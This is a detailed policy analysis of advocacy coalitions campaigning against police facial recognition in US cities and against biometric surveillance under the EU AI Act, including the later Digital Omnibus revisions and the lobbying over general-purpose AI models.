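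Minneapolis shows how an outside event can help a campaign. A coalition there had wanted a general law on police surveillance and military equipment. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in the city in May 2020, the coalition concentrated on facial recognition, which many people feared the police were using to identify protesters. The council voted 13 to 0 for a ban in February 2021. Mohamed, who worked on the campaign, thought the original proposal would have been harder to sell to an average middle-aged white resident before that summer. Birkland's point about disasters applies here, since the coalition already existed when Floyd was murdered. The ordinance also bars the police from using companies such as Clearview AI, which sells searches of photographs taken from social media. Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police* reports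 that the police also may not ask the county sheriff to run searches for them.

### Biased, or dangerous even when accurate

The coalitions argued that the software makes more mistakes with women and people of colour (the bias frame) and that it lets the government identify anyone who walks past a camera (the surveillance frame).

The ACLU of Northern California's *Sample Coalition Letter Supporting a Ban on Government Facial Recognition Technology* argues for a ban on grounds of both surveillance and bias. It warns that police could log who attended a rally, a religious service or an abortion clinic. As evidence of bias, it cites a December 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested many companies' algorithms and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, depending on the algorithm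 and the type of search. It also cites the ACLU's own test of Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people under arrest. People of colour made up 39 percent of the false matches but 20 percent of Congress.

Bias is much easier to prove than harm from surveillance, because researchers can measure it in a laboratory and the campaign could put forward someone like Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested in Detroit. There are few such witnesses to surveillance, because police often don't disclose that they used the software and people who have been tracked may never find out. Others may stay away from a protest to avoid being tracked, which leaves no record.

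Public opinion also depends on the question asked. In a poll cited in the ACLU's letter, 79 percent of likely voters in the San Francisco Bay Area opposed letting the government monitor and track people through biometric information. Yet polls cited by Vice found that about half of Americans trust the police to use facial recognition. Arguments against surveillance can therefore be popular, but officials can get a different answer by asking about catching criminals.

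Objections about bias are also much easier to answer with better software. As The Crime Report notes, the NIST study found that systems varied widely in accuracy, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed San Francisco's ban, stressed that the most accurate systems showed no significant demographic bias.

A facial recognition system can become much more accurate without removing the inequality in its errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of photographs of white men and 1 in 1,000 pairs of photographs of Black women. If a new version makes every error 100 times rarer, the rate for Black women falls to 1 in 100,000, the old rate for white men, but they are still 100 times more likely to suffer a false match. A supplier can reasonably call that progress. At that rate, however, a search through a million photographs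 would still return about ten wrong faces, and the surveillance problem has grown because the system is better at picking people out of a crowd.

In its letter, the ACLU argues that even a perfect algorithm would search databases of arrest photographs, in which Black people are overrepresented because police have arrested them more often, and it asks councils for a ban regardless of accuracy. Fight for the Future based its case more on surveillance. Its deputy director, Evan Greer, compared facial recognition to nuclear weapons and called regulation "a trap" because it skips the question of whether the technology should exist. But councils tended to give accuracy as a reason when they voted. Minneapolis cited the harm to communities of colour and doubts about the technology's reliability, according to The Star's *US city passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others*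 (2021).

### Virginia: answering the bias argument

Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in April 2021. Journalists had revealed that officers were using Clearview AI, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge. Lashrecse Aird, the Democratic delegate behind the bill, had planned only to require police to get local approval, but found enough support in the state Senate for a ban.

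A year later the legislature reversed itself. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), a Reuters report, explains that the companies had little say in the original law and sent lobbyists the next time. From July 2022, police could use any tool that scored at least 98 percent in a NIST test with minimal variation between demographic groups. The new law still bars police from scanning faces in real time, and a match alone can't justify a warrant.

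The accuracy rule responded directly to campaigners' argument about bias, and it used the same laboratory whose study they had cited. Newer tests also helped the companies. NIST had recorded large improvements across the industry, and the Department of Homeland Security found little difference in accuracy by skin tone or gender. But the General Services Administration, another federal agency, reported the same spring that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared the rule to tackling police brutality by checking that the gun isn't racist.

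Opponents in Virginia came from across the political spectrum, according to the ACLU of Virginia, but that was not enough to save the ban. Aird thought the companies wanted a model law to use against bans in other states. Campaigners had spread their own text from city to city in the same way, and a better-funded opponent of the bans could copy the method.

### New Orleans: crime as a rival frame

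New Orleans police said for years that they did not use facial recognition. When activists learned in late 2020 that they did, the city council passed a ban that also covered most automated licence plate readers and some other surveillance tools. The local coalition, Eye on Surveillance, had to persuade one councillor that the cameras would not stop illegal rubbish dumping in her district. Unlike Oakland's police, the New Orleans department already used the technology, and it kept fighting the ban.

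By 2022, homicide reports over two years had risen 67 percent from the previous two years. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the council to repeal the ban because "technology is needed to solve these crimes". His argument was a complete frame in Benford and Snow's sense, with a problem, a remedy and an urgent reason to act. It also meant that a councillor who had asked what the software would do to residents now had to explain why the police should work without it.

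EPIC (2022) joined a coalition led by Fight for the Future that told the New Orleans City Council the banned technologies had no demonstrated effect on crime. Eye on Surveillance said the city must not go backward by lifting the ban. The council overturned it in July 2022 without requiring Police Superintendent Shaun Ferguson to show that it had caused any of the city's killings.

Police records from the following months support the coalition's claim about crime. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports that New Orleans police made 15 requests to use the software between October 2022 and July 2023, 14 to identify Black men and one to identify a Black woman. They cancelled one request, and the department refused another. The other 13 searches produced five possible identities, two of them bad matches, and led to no arrests. Thirteen searches are too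 few to show that the software never helps, but the results hardly support the idea that the city needed it to fight murder.

The same argument also worked against restrictions elsewhere. California barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras, but only for three years, because state senators insisted on an end date. When ACLU lawyers tried to make the ban permanent, news about shop robberies strengthened the opposition, and it lapsed in January 2023. In West Lafayette, Indiana, a ban advanced by five votes to four but failed after the mayor, a former police officer, promised a veto. Its sponsor said worry about police morale was dominating people's reactions.

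### Counting the bans

Published totals differ because people count different things. The table lists cities from Vice's timeline, which draws on Fight for the Future's data, and from other news reports. The 2021 total comes from Biometric Update.

| Year | Local bans passed | Bans or limits that ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7: San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda, Brookline, Northampton | None reported |
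| 2020 | 10: Boston, Cambridge, Springfield, Easthampton, Jackson, Portland (Maine), Portland (Oregon), Pittsburgh, Madison, New Orleans | None reported |
| 2021 | 5, including Minneapolis | None reported |
| 2022 | None | New Orleans; the state ban in Virginia |
| 2023 | 1: Anchorage | California's limit on body cameras |

Pittsburgh and Madison may not count as having bans. Pittsburgh's law does not apply to software that other police forces share, and Madison's police may still use facial recognition to investigate human trafficking. Without these two, Minneapolis is the 16th city with a ban, which matches Vice's count. Springfield's ban was meant to last only until the police had a satisfactory policy. Vermont also passed a state ban in 2020, and some totals count states along with cities.

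Cities passed 22 new bans in three years, but only one in the next two, 2022 and 2023. *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that the Anchorage Assembly voted 10 to 1 in April 2023 to ban city agencies from using the technology. A later Biometric Update article on New Orleans wrongly says that there were no bans in either year. Anchorage allows exceptions, for instance for missing children and investigations shared with other agencies, but so do cities that appear on every list of bans.

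About 17 to 23 local bans on facial recognition are probably still in force in 2026. The lower figure is based on the 17 bans that EFF compared in 2022, and the higher one on Biometric Update's count of about 23 by the end of 2021. Both leave out New Orleans and include Anchorage. The estimate assumes that no other council has repealed a ban or let one expire. It may also miss some bans, since Austin, Texas, bars city employees from using facial recognition but is absent from most lists.

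### What police do under a ban

Police who are barred from running facial recognition searches can ask another agency or a company to run them, and whether a ban allows this can remain in dispute until somebody sues. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found that officials in six of the cities believed they could still use results from state and federal agencies or private companies. In Northampton, the police chief said that officers could accept results from either source. An ACLU lawyer disagreed, saying that the city's law forbids them to spend even staff time on facial recognition and has no exceptions.

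In 2020, San Francisco's police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun and asked other agencies for help. A regional intelligence centre, which the city's ban does not cover, ran the photograph through its software and sent back a name. The police said that officers had already recognised the man, and promised not to use such matches in future. But Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reported in 2024 that they had again obtained searches from the regional centre and from police in neighbouring Daly City, none of which succeeded. Austin's police made 13 requests to a nearby department with access to Clearview AI, and some led to arrests.

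These departments did their own venue shopping by moving searches to places where the rule did not apply. A ban's wording can close part of this gap. EFF found that 12 of the 17 bans it compared had no exemption for information from other agencies. Berkeley's ban forbids officials from requesting or using facial recognition information from any source, and New Orleans's ban covered matches made with a city official's knowledge. Enforcement is harder because, as Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts pointed out, police may not know how a tip originated, and a shop's security staff can use facial recognition before calling the police.

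In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. Amazon spent $12,000 on lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before, and the local business association asked for exemptions for banks, hotels, airlines and retailers. Other city councils mostly did not restrict businesses, which may be why they met less resistance.

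A ban still limits the use of facial recognition even when police can evade it. The 13 requests by Austin police are far fewer than the searches a department with its own software might run, and a city without a system can't connect one to its street cameras. But nobody has compared searches before and after a ban, or crime in cities with and without one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Limits instead of bans

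While city bans stalled, states passed weaker rules that cover far more people. Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025) lists 15 states with limits on police use at the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022. Seven of them forbid arrests based only on a facial recognition match. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first to require a warrant in most cases, and Maryland restricted searches to serious crimes and required prosecutors to tell defendants about the searches. ID Tech Wire's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025) gives a higher total of nearly two dozen states, which includes laws on commercial use.

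Laperruque, who works for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, argues that requiring a warrant puts little burden on the police. A photograph of someone committing a crime is good evidence for a judge, whereas a photograph of a crowd at a demonstration is not. A warrant requirement addresses part of the surveillance frame without a ban, just as Virginia's accuracy test addressed the bias frame. It would not satisfy Greer, since the police would keep the technology. Montana and Utah are Republican states with no city on the lists of bans, so their laws don't look like the result of cities copying one another.

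Some limits on the technology also came through the courts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that defendants have a right to know when police used facial recognition on them. Williams and the ACLU settled a lawsuit with Detroit in 2024. Under the settlement, police must find other evidence before they put a matched person in a photo line-up, a rule the city council did not vote on.

The debate continued in 2026 in state legislatures and city councils. In February Aisha Gomez, a member of Minnesota's House of Representatives, introduced a bill to ban all state and local government use of facial recognition, as Townhall's *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition* (2026) reports. The bill would extend the Minneapolis rule statewide, through the kind of legislature that campaigners had avoided. In March the Fresno City Council took the opposite position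 and directed the city's lawyer to seek a court order, through *In Support of Criminal Facial Recognition Technology at City Hall* (2026). In May Connecticut passed a law requiring businesses to post signs if they use facial recognition.

Cameras with facial recognition now monitor the streets of New Orleans, according to *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, an August 2026 article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs. Only 19 months earlier, Laperruque had written that no US police force was known to scan crowds in this way. Opponents of other surveillance can still turn to city councils. In November 2026, San Diego's council decided to get rid of surveillance cameras (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). European campaigners took their demand for a ban on biometric surveillance to a single legislature whose law would bind 27 countries.

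## The campaign against biometric surveillance in the EU AI Act

Campaigners against facial recognition in the European Union had to deal with three institutions for three years, and two years later they had to defend the result. US campaigners could win a ban from one city council in a few months. Most of the EU campaigners worked through EDRi, whose allies on AI included disability, migrant and consumer organisations.

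### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the law. The directly elected European Parliament amends the draft in committee and then votes on it in full session. Separately, the Council, in which ministers represent the 27 national governments, agrees on a common position. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council then work out a single text in a private meeting called a trilogue, with the Commission as mediator. Both bodies have to approve that text before it becomes law.

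Campaigners can influence some of these steps more easily than others. The Commission usually holds a public consultation before it drafts a law. Citizens can also start a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign it, though it need not propose a law. Members of the Parliament can propose amendments, and the biggest votes are public, so members may have to defend how they voted. The Council's governments do most of their bargaining in private, and a group in Brussels needs allies who can lobby national ministries. The trilogue is the hardest step to influence, because outsiders usually see the drafts only when they leak.

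### A petition that fell short

EDRi and its partners ran the Reclaim Your Face campaign to get the EU to outlaw "biometric mass surveillance", meaning the use of people's faces or other bodily traits to watch them without a specific reason. Their citizens' initiative opened in January 2021 and closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 of the one million signatures it needed, so the Commission did not have to answer it.

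Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) notes that only six of the 90 European Citizens' Initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and that all six had used targeted advertising on social media. As a privacy campaign, Reclaim Your Face could hardly buy adverts that rely on people's personal data, so its partners wrote to their own supporters instead, and volunteers collected signatures on paper in the street.

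The petition was more useful for building a coalition. It brought together 76 organisations from 20 EU countries, including LGBTQ+ advocates, football supporters, a Roma and Sinti rights group, and UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions. As in San Francisco, each could describe the harm to its own members. Stadiums and police have scanned football fans, for example.

The campaign's local partners also won some cases. Greece's data protection authority fined Clearview AI 20 million euros after a complaint by the campaign's Greek partner, Homo Digitalis. Italy's authority fined the company the same amount after complaints that included some from the coalition. The campaign can reasonably claim credit for these fines because its members began the proceedings. In Portugal, the campaign wrote to the main parties about a video surveillance bill that the country later dropped.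 Its claim to credit there is weaker because governments abandon bills for many reasons.

### Demands and amendments

On 21 April 2021, three months after the petition opened, the Commission published its draft AI Act. According to *European Commission*, a legal note from the European Audiovisual Observatory, the draft would have banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places "except in certain circumstances". This technology recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. The exceptions included finding people suspected of certain crimes and preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to somebody's life. The ban did not cover use by shops or police searches of recorded footage.

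EDRi complained in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* that the draft left most cases untouched. Reclaim Your Face still took credit for the draft including any ban. The claim is plausible, because members of the European Parliament had backed the campaign's call and asked the Commission for a ban before the draft appeared. But the Commission had been working on the law since 2020, and the campaign's account doesn't show what officials would have written without the campaign.

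Other institutions soon took the campaign's side. In June 2021 the EU's two main data protection bodies called for a ban, and in October the Parliament passed a non-binding resolution against police use of biometric data for "mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". With these official allies, the campaign resembled one of Sabatier's advocacy coalitions, which include officials as well as interest groups.

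The campaigners then turned their demand into amendments. Ten organisations drafted the joint statement of November 2021, and 114 signed it. The drafting group was about as large as lobbying coalitions usually get, according to the survey of US state lobbyists. The drafters included EDRi, the European Disability Forum, PICUM and ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting. The statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, called for a ban on remote biometric identification by "all actors, not just law enforcement", whether live or afterwards. It also called for companies to be stopped from selling systems that buyers would foreseeably use in prohibited ways.

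In May 2022, 53 organisations sent members of the Parliament an open letter, published by ARTICLE 19 (2022), a group that defends freedom of expression. The letter asked them to extend the ban to private companies and all public bodies, to cover searches of recordings, and to "delete the exceptions to the prohibition". The signatories made clear that people could still unlock a phone with their face or use an automatic passport gate, which made it harder for opponents to present the ban as a threat to ordinary conveniences.

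In the letter, the signatories also argued that a partial ban could be legally worse than none. EU data protection law already restricts the use of biometric data, and they believed it made mass scanning illegal. If the AI Act listed the occasions on which police may scan crowds, they argued, the list would give police a new legal basis for doing so. This is why campaigners who had won a partial ban in the first draft spent the next two years attacking it.

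Later that month, according to the campaign, both members leading the Parliament's work on the Act supported a broader ban. One of them, Dragoș Tudorache of the liberal Renew group, promised to propose amendments himself. The campaign had sent the letter, met leading members and published newspaper articles, so it is impossible to tell which of these mattered most, or whether the two members had already made up their minds.

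### The Council and the Parliament move apart

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that the position weakened the Commission's ban on live identification and exempted police and migration authorities from some of the rules for high-risk systems. The Act allows high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or deciding welfare claims, but regulates them closely.

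In spring 2023 the European Parliament's committees backed a complete ban on live remote biometric identification in public places and a ban on most searches of recordings. Access Now, an international digital rights group, also welcomed a ban on emotion recognition (software that claims to read feelings from a face or voice) in policing, border control, workplaces and education.

On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament approved its text of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, had tried at the last minute to undo the committees' agreement on biometric surveillance but failed. EDRi called the vote the culmination of years of work by the campaign, in a statement reproduced in EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition*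 (2023).

Even at this high point the coalition lost some votes. The Parliament refused to ban AI that helps border guards push migrants back illegally or that profiles migrants in discriminatory ways. It also rejected a right for public interest organisations to bring complaints and a right to an explanation of decisions made with any AI system, limiting the latter to high-risk systems. The coalition's 2021 statement had included all of these demands except the ban on AI used in pushbacks. Unlike its demand on facial recognition, which protected everyone in public, including voters, the coalition's border demands protected people who cannot vote.

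### What survived the trilogue

The trilogue began on the evening of the Parliament's vote. More than 100 members of the coalition could no longer influence the wording through public votes, so they turned to joint statements. In Amnesty International's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, civil society groups asked negotiators to limit "harmful and discriminatory surveillance" by police, migration and security authorities.

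Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the Council had got the Parliament to give up its complete ban on live biometric identification. Police could use it to prevent terrorist attacks, for example, or to find victims or people suspected of listed serious crimes, if they first obtained authorisation and assessed the risk to fundamental rights. The Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described this as a "limitation" on police use.

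The table sets the campaign's demand beside the decision at each step.

| Step | What campaigners asked for | What the institutions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | A new law that bans "biometric mass surveillance" | A ban on live use by police in public places, "except in certain circumstances" |
| Council position, December 2022 | A ban for "all actors, not just law enforcement" | A weaker ban than in the draft, and more exemptions for police and migration authorities |
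| Parliament vote, June 2023 | "Delete the exceptions to the prohibition" | A ban on "all live, and most retrospective, uses" |
| Final deal, December 2023 | Limits on "harmful and discriminatory surveillance" by the authorities | A ban on live use by police with three kinds of exception; searches of recordings allowed under conditions |

The final law's rules on live facial recognition were a heavy defeat for the campaign compared with the Parliament's vote, but they were close to the Commission's first draft. Both the draft and the final law banned police use in principle, with exceptions for finding victims and suspects and for preventing serious threats.

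The coalition gained more on related issues. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act bans AI systems that collect photographs from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases, as Clearview AI does. The Act also bans software that sorts people by certain sensitive traits inferred from their bodies, though not by gender, health or disability. It treats every system for searching recordings as high-risk, so police need authorisation for targeted searches and an outside body must certify the software.

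Each country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and any country can choose a complete ban instead. The campaign had sought one rule for all 27 countries, but now had a reason to lobby each national government. The EDRi guide therefore lists more than a dozen opportunities for further campaigning, and reports political support for stricter national rules in Austria and Germany.

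A government can also ignore the Act's limits. In March 2025, a month after the ban took effect, Hungary changed its laws to let police use live identification against protesters, including people at the Budapest Pride march, and for minor offences. In *One year of the AI Act*, EDRi argued that this breached the Act and complained that EU lawmakers had not intervened despite constant pressure from civil society.

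### Why rights protection rose and fell

The legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto studied how the institutions' positions changed between the draft and the final text. She used process tracing, a method that reconstructs a decision step by step to look for evidence of what caused each change. *Fundamental rights protection in the AI Act*, the Hertie School's announcement of a talk she gave there, describes a general shift. The Commission first treated AI as a product sold across the EU's internal market, and the debate then moved towards the approach of data protection law, which starts from people's rights.

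Palmiotto (2024), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, found that the trilogue was the decisive stage. The Parliament succeeded overall in adding safeguards there, but the Council had the most influence on policing, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes the Council's influence to governments' reluctance to give the EU power over matters so closely tied to national sovereignty.

The fate of emotion recognition fits her account well. The Parliament wanted to ban it in policing, migration, workplaces and education. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* reports that policing and migration were dropped from the ban under pressure from member states, while workplaces and education stayed in. Governments accepted a rule that would bind employers and schools but resisted one that would bind their own police. The strength of the campaign's arguments cannot explain this difference,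 because the software and the evidence against it were the same in all four settings.

Baumgartner and Jones's idea of venue shopping suggests why the campaign could do little about this. Its best venue was the Parliament, which could not make law alone, and the closed negotiations that followed gave a veto to the institution campaigners had persuaded least. Moving from a public vote to closed negotiations was also the opposite of what Schattschneider recommends to the weaker side. Palmiotto's study is limited evidence about coalitions, however, because it explains the result by the institutions' interests and does not measure what campaigners contributed to the Parliament's position.

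### What trade unions got

Unions were part of this coalition but did not lead it. UNI Europa joined Reclaim Your Face, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union signed the 2021 statement, which included "worker status" among the vulnerabilities that AI systems should not exploit. The European Trade Union Confederation, Europe's main union body, also wanted a separate EU directive on algorithms at work, which the AI Act was never likely to provide.

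The ban on emotion recognition at work was the unions' clearest gain. The Commission's draft would only have required organisations to tell people they were using such software. Under the final Act, a call centre may not use software to judge whether its staff sound cheerful enough, a practice close to the smile monitoring that the AFL-CIO objects to in the United States. The Act makes an exception for "medical or safety reasons", which EDRi calls a loophole. An employer could use it to justify software that detects tiredness in lorry drivers, and might then be tempted to use the same recordings to assess their attitude.

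Software for hiring, managing and monitoring workers is otherwise legal but classified as high-risk. Employers have to inform workers and their representatives before using it, and countries may pass laws that protect workers better. This duty to inform is much weaker than the bargaining that unions made their priority, since an employer can meet it by sending a notice. But unions can learn from the notice that there is something to bargain about, which workers often do not know.

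The coalition's broader demand for an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights also benefits workers, but lawmakers weakened it. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) points out that organisations must list the risks to people but are not explicitly required to decide whether those risks are acceptable. In the last stages, negotiators also removed a requirement to consult civil society and affected people. A works council might have used that requirement to get a say in the assessment.

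### The Digital Omnibus

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules for high-risk systems were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing those rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several laws that it presented as simplification.

The Commission had a practical argument for delay. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that they complied with the Act, and the standards were late. Many national governments had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. A company could have faced fines for breaking requirements that nobody had yet explained in detail. Campaigners answered that the Commission should have supplied guidance and money for enforcement instead of reopening the law. They could also have pointed out that the 114 groups had objected in 2021 to how much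 the draft left to standards bodies.

Opposition to the Commission's proposal to change the AI Act began before it was public. In Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, 127 civil society organisations, trade unions and other defenders of the public interest called the "technical streamlining" a covert attempt to dismantle protections. When the proposal appeared, campaigners focused on one clause, which would have abolished a registration requirement. The Act lets a company decide that its system does not pose a high risk, even if it is used in a high-risk field such as hiring, as long as the company enters it in a public EU database. Without that requirement, regulators and the public would have had no list of the companies that had exempted themselves.

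EDRi's *AI Omnibus* reports that sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals wrote to defend the database. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* cites the Commission's own estimate that abolishing the entry would save about 100 euros on average. The groups could contrast this small saving with a clear loss of information, and both the Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion.

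On 15 April 2026, just before the trilogue, 41 organisations asked all three institutions to reject the whole package. In an open letter published by EDRi (2026), they objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and held no adequate public consultation. They also criticised changes that would make it harder for human rights and equality bodies to obtain documents from companies and public institutions, and amendments that would weaken protection in medical AI. Digital Watch's *Civil society urges stronger EU AI Act protections* attributed the objections to ARTICLE 19 with more than 40 other groups, but ARTICLE 19 was one of the 41 signatories and the letter names no leader. No trade union or existential-risk group signed it.

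Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May. It became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Subject | What the groups wanted | What the regulation provides |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026, as planned | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027, as planned | 2 August 2028 |
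| Public entry for systems that companies exempt | Keep it in full | Companies still register, but need not give their reasons or the countries where they sell the system |
| AI in machinery | Keep it under the AI Act | It moves to machinery law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements by August 2028 |
| Documents for human rights and equality bodies | Direct requests to companies and public institutions | Requests through the authority that enforces the Act, without affecting powers under other laws |

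The delay does not affect the bans on live identification by police and on emotion recognition at work, which have applied since February 2025. But the conditions for police searches of recorded footage, which campaigners had reluctantly accepted in place of a ban, now start 16 months late, as does employers' duty to tell workers about high-risk AI.

A company that puts a system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2030 to comply. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine organisations warned that the exemption rewards companies for launching products early.

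They also criticised the change to machinery law because that law is mainly about injuries, while a machine can also set a worker's pace or monitor performance. But the regulation requires protection "consistent with" the AI Act, and software for managing workers remains on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. How much protection workers lose will therefore depend on what the Commission writes by 2028 and on which law regulators apply to a machine that also monitors its operator.

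Another clause reopened an old disagreement between privacy and civil rights aims. The Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The regulation extends this to other developers and to organisations that use AI, but only where strictly necessary, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The nine organisations still objected, because the rule would make sensitive data a normal part of AI development and because regulators watch systems outside the high-risk category less closely. In the invented example of bill B, a duty to delete the data was enough to keep the privacy group in the alliance, but a real privacy group may need more.

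### Why defending a law is different

In 2021 the coalition was asking for something new, so any part of it was progress, but by 2026 the same groups were trying to prevent changes and every compromise was a loss. It is also difficult to rally supporters around a harm that was avoided. The nine organisations counted the survival of the database among the "main outcomes" but refused to celebrate it, since companies would still publish less than the original Act required.

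Defenders of an existing law usually have an advantage because their opponents need a majority to change it. The timetable removed much of that advantage. If the Parliament and the Council had failed to agree, the high-risk rules would have started in August 2026 without the standards that companies were waiting for, so lawmakers who cared about the Act could see a delay as the way to save it. Nobody had yet used the rules to contest a rejected job application either, so no one would lose a protection they had experienced, while companies could already describe the cost of preparing.

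Calling the changes "simplification" also made the coalition's task harder, because it made them seem technical. A bill about deadlines and database fields attracts less public interest than cameras that recognise passers-by. The campaigners responded with words such as "rollback", but they had no identifiable victim like Robert Williams, because the harm from a delayed safeguard has yet to happen.

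Lawmakers also added two popular bans to the package, one on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that produce images of child sexual abuse. Both apply from 2 December 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the Parliament adopted its position on the package by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Members could hardly vote against the delay without also voting against the bans, so the result is weak evidence of how many supported the delay itself. However, the Parliament had also moved to the right in the 2024 elections, which cost the coalition some of its old allies.

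Campaigners called for the simplification package to be rejected, while asking for changes if rejection failed. It did fail, but the requested changes preserved the database and the assessment of fundamental rights. Consumer and healthcare groups concerned about medical AI helped defend the Act's scope, according to MLex's *EU AI simplification package risks 'loophole' in AI Act scope*. Machinery was the only regulated product category removed from the Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the groups achieved, since the Parliament and the Council had their own reasons not to reopen a compromise. A European Parliament research briefing (2026) had warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations.

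The nine organisations expect more such fights. They argued that if companies can reopen rules before the rules apply, implementation becomes a "second legislative arena". A company with a permanent office in Brussels can easily stay involved during implementation, but a coalition of small groups has to find staff for it while the Commission is also reopening data protection law.

### The Advisory Forum

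The Act gives civil society one formal place in this later stage, the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and national governments on how to apply the law. Its members must include companies, researchers and civil society. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission then took about nine months to choose the members. CADE's *Civil society urges EU AI Office to establish Advisory Forum* reports that in April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers complained that discussions were happening through narrower channels that favoured groups with existing contacts in Brussels.

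The European Commission announced the Forum's members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Negotiators had already settled the text of the Omnibus, so the Forum, which was meant to advise on the Act, could not advise on its largest revision. The Forum was due to meet for the first time on 19 June. The EU's agency for fundamental rights, a permanent member, reports that the Commission chose the 174 other members, who serve two-year terms, from more than 700 applications (FRA, 2026).

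In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which has a staff member on the Forum, counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total. Fewer may represent rights groups, because business associations can also register as non-profits. In July 2026 the Forum still had no rules of procedure and no co-chairs, and members did not know how they would vote or who would sit in the working groups.

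## General-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act

Most campaigners against biometric surveillance wanted the EU AI Act to control how police forces, employers and shops use AI. A smaller set of lobbyists wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI models as well. These models, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk group, began asking for this coverage in 2021. In 2023 a group of AI ethics researchers asked for much the same thing. The group included Timnit Gebru, who has called existential risk a diversion.

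### A gap in the first draft

The Commission's 2021 draft set duties according to an AI system's purpose. Software for sorting job applications counted as high-risk because hiring was on the Commission's list. A language model that can sort applications, write poems and answer medical questions has no single purpose, so its developer had almost no duties. A start-up that turned that model into a hiring tool would have had to meet the requirements on data quality and testing, although only the developer knew what data the model was trained on.

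The Council took up general-purpose AI in late 2021, under Slovenia's presidency. The Slovenian text mentioned "general purpose AI systems" but left them outside the Act unless someone used them for a purpose it covered. In May 2022 France, which had taken over the presidency, proposed including them. Developers would have to show that their systems were accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack, and maintain a risk management system.

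The Future of Life Institute presented this as a success in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), under the headline "France backs major FLI position", and noted that it had wanted the change since the first draft. Just before the French proposal, the institute had held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor working with the Ada Lovelace Institute. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute also wrote an article with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, asking the EU to make developers explicitly responsible (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI*, 2022). An existential-risk group and a civil liberties group were already making the same argument six months before ChatGPT came out.

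### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels

The institute opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as negotiations on the Act began. NEWS.am, retelling a Politico report, describes a team of three that included Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, called them "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, but thought they sometimes worried too much about technology. Like the rights groups, the team also wanted a broader ban on manipulative AI.

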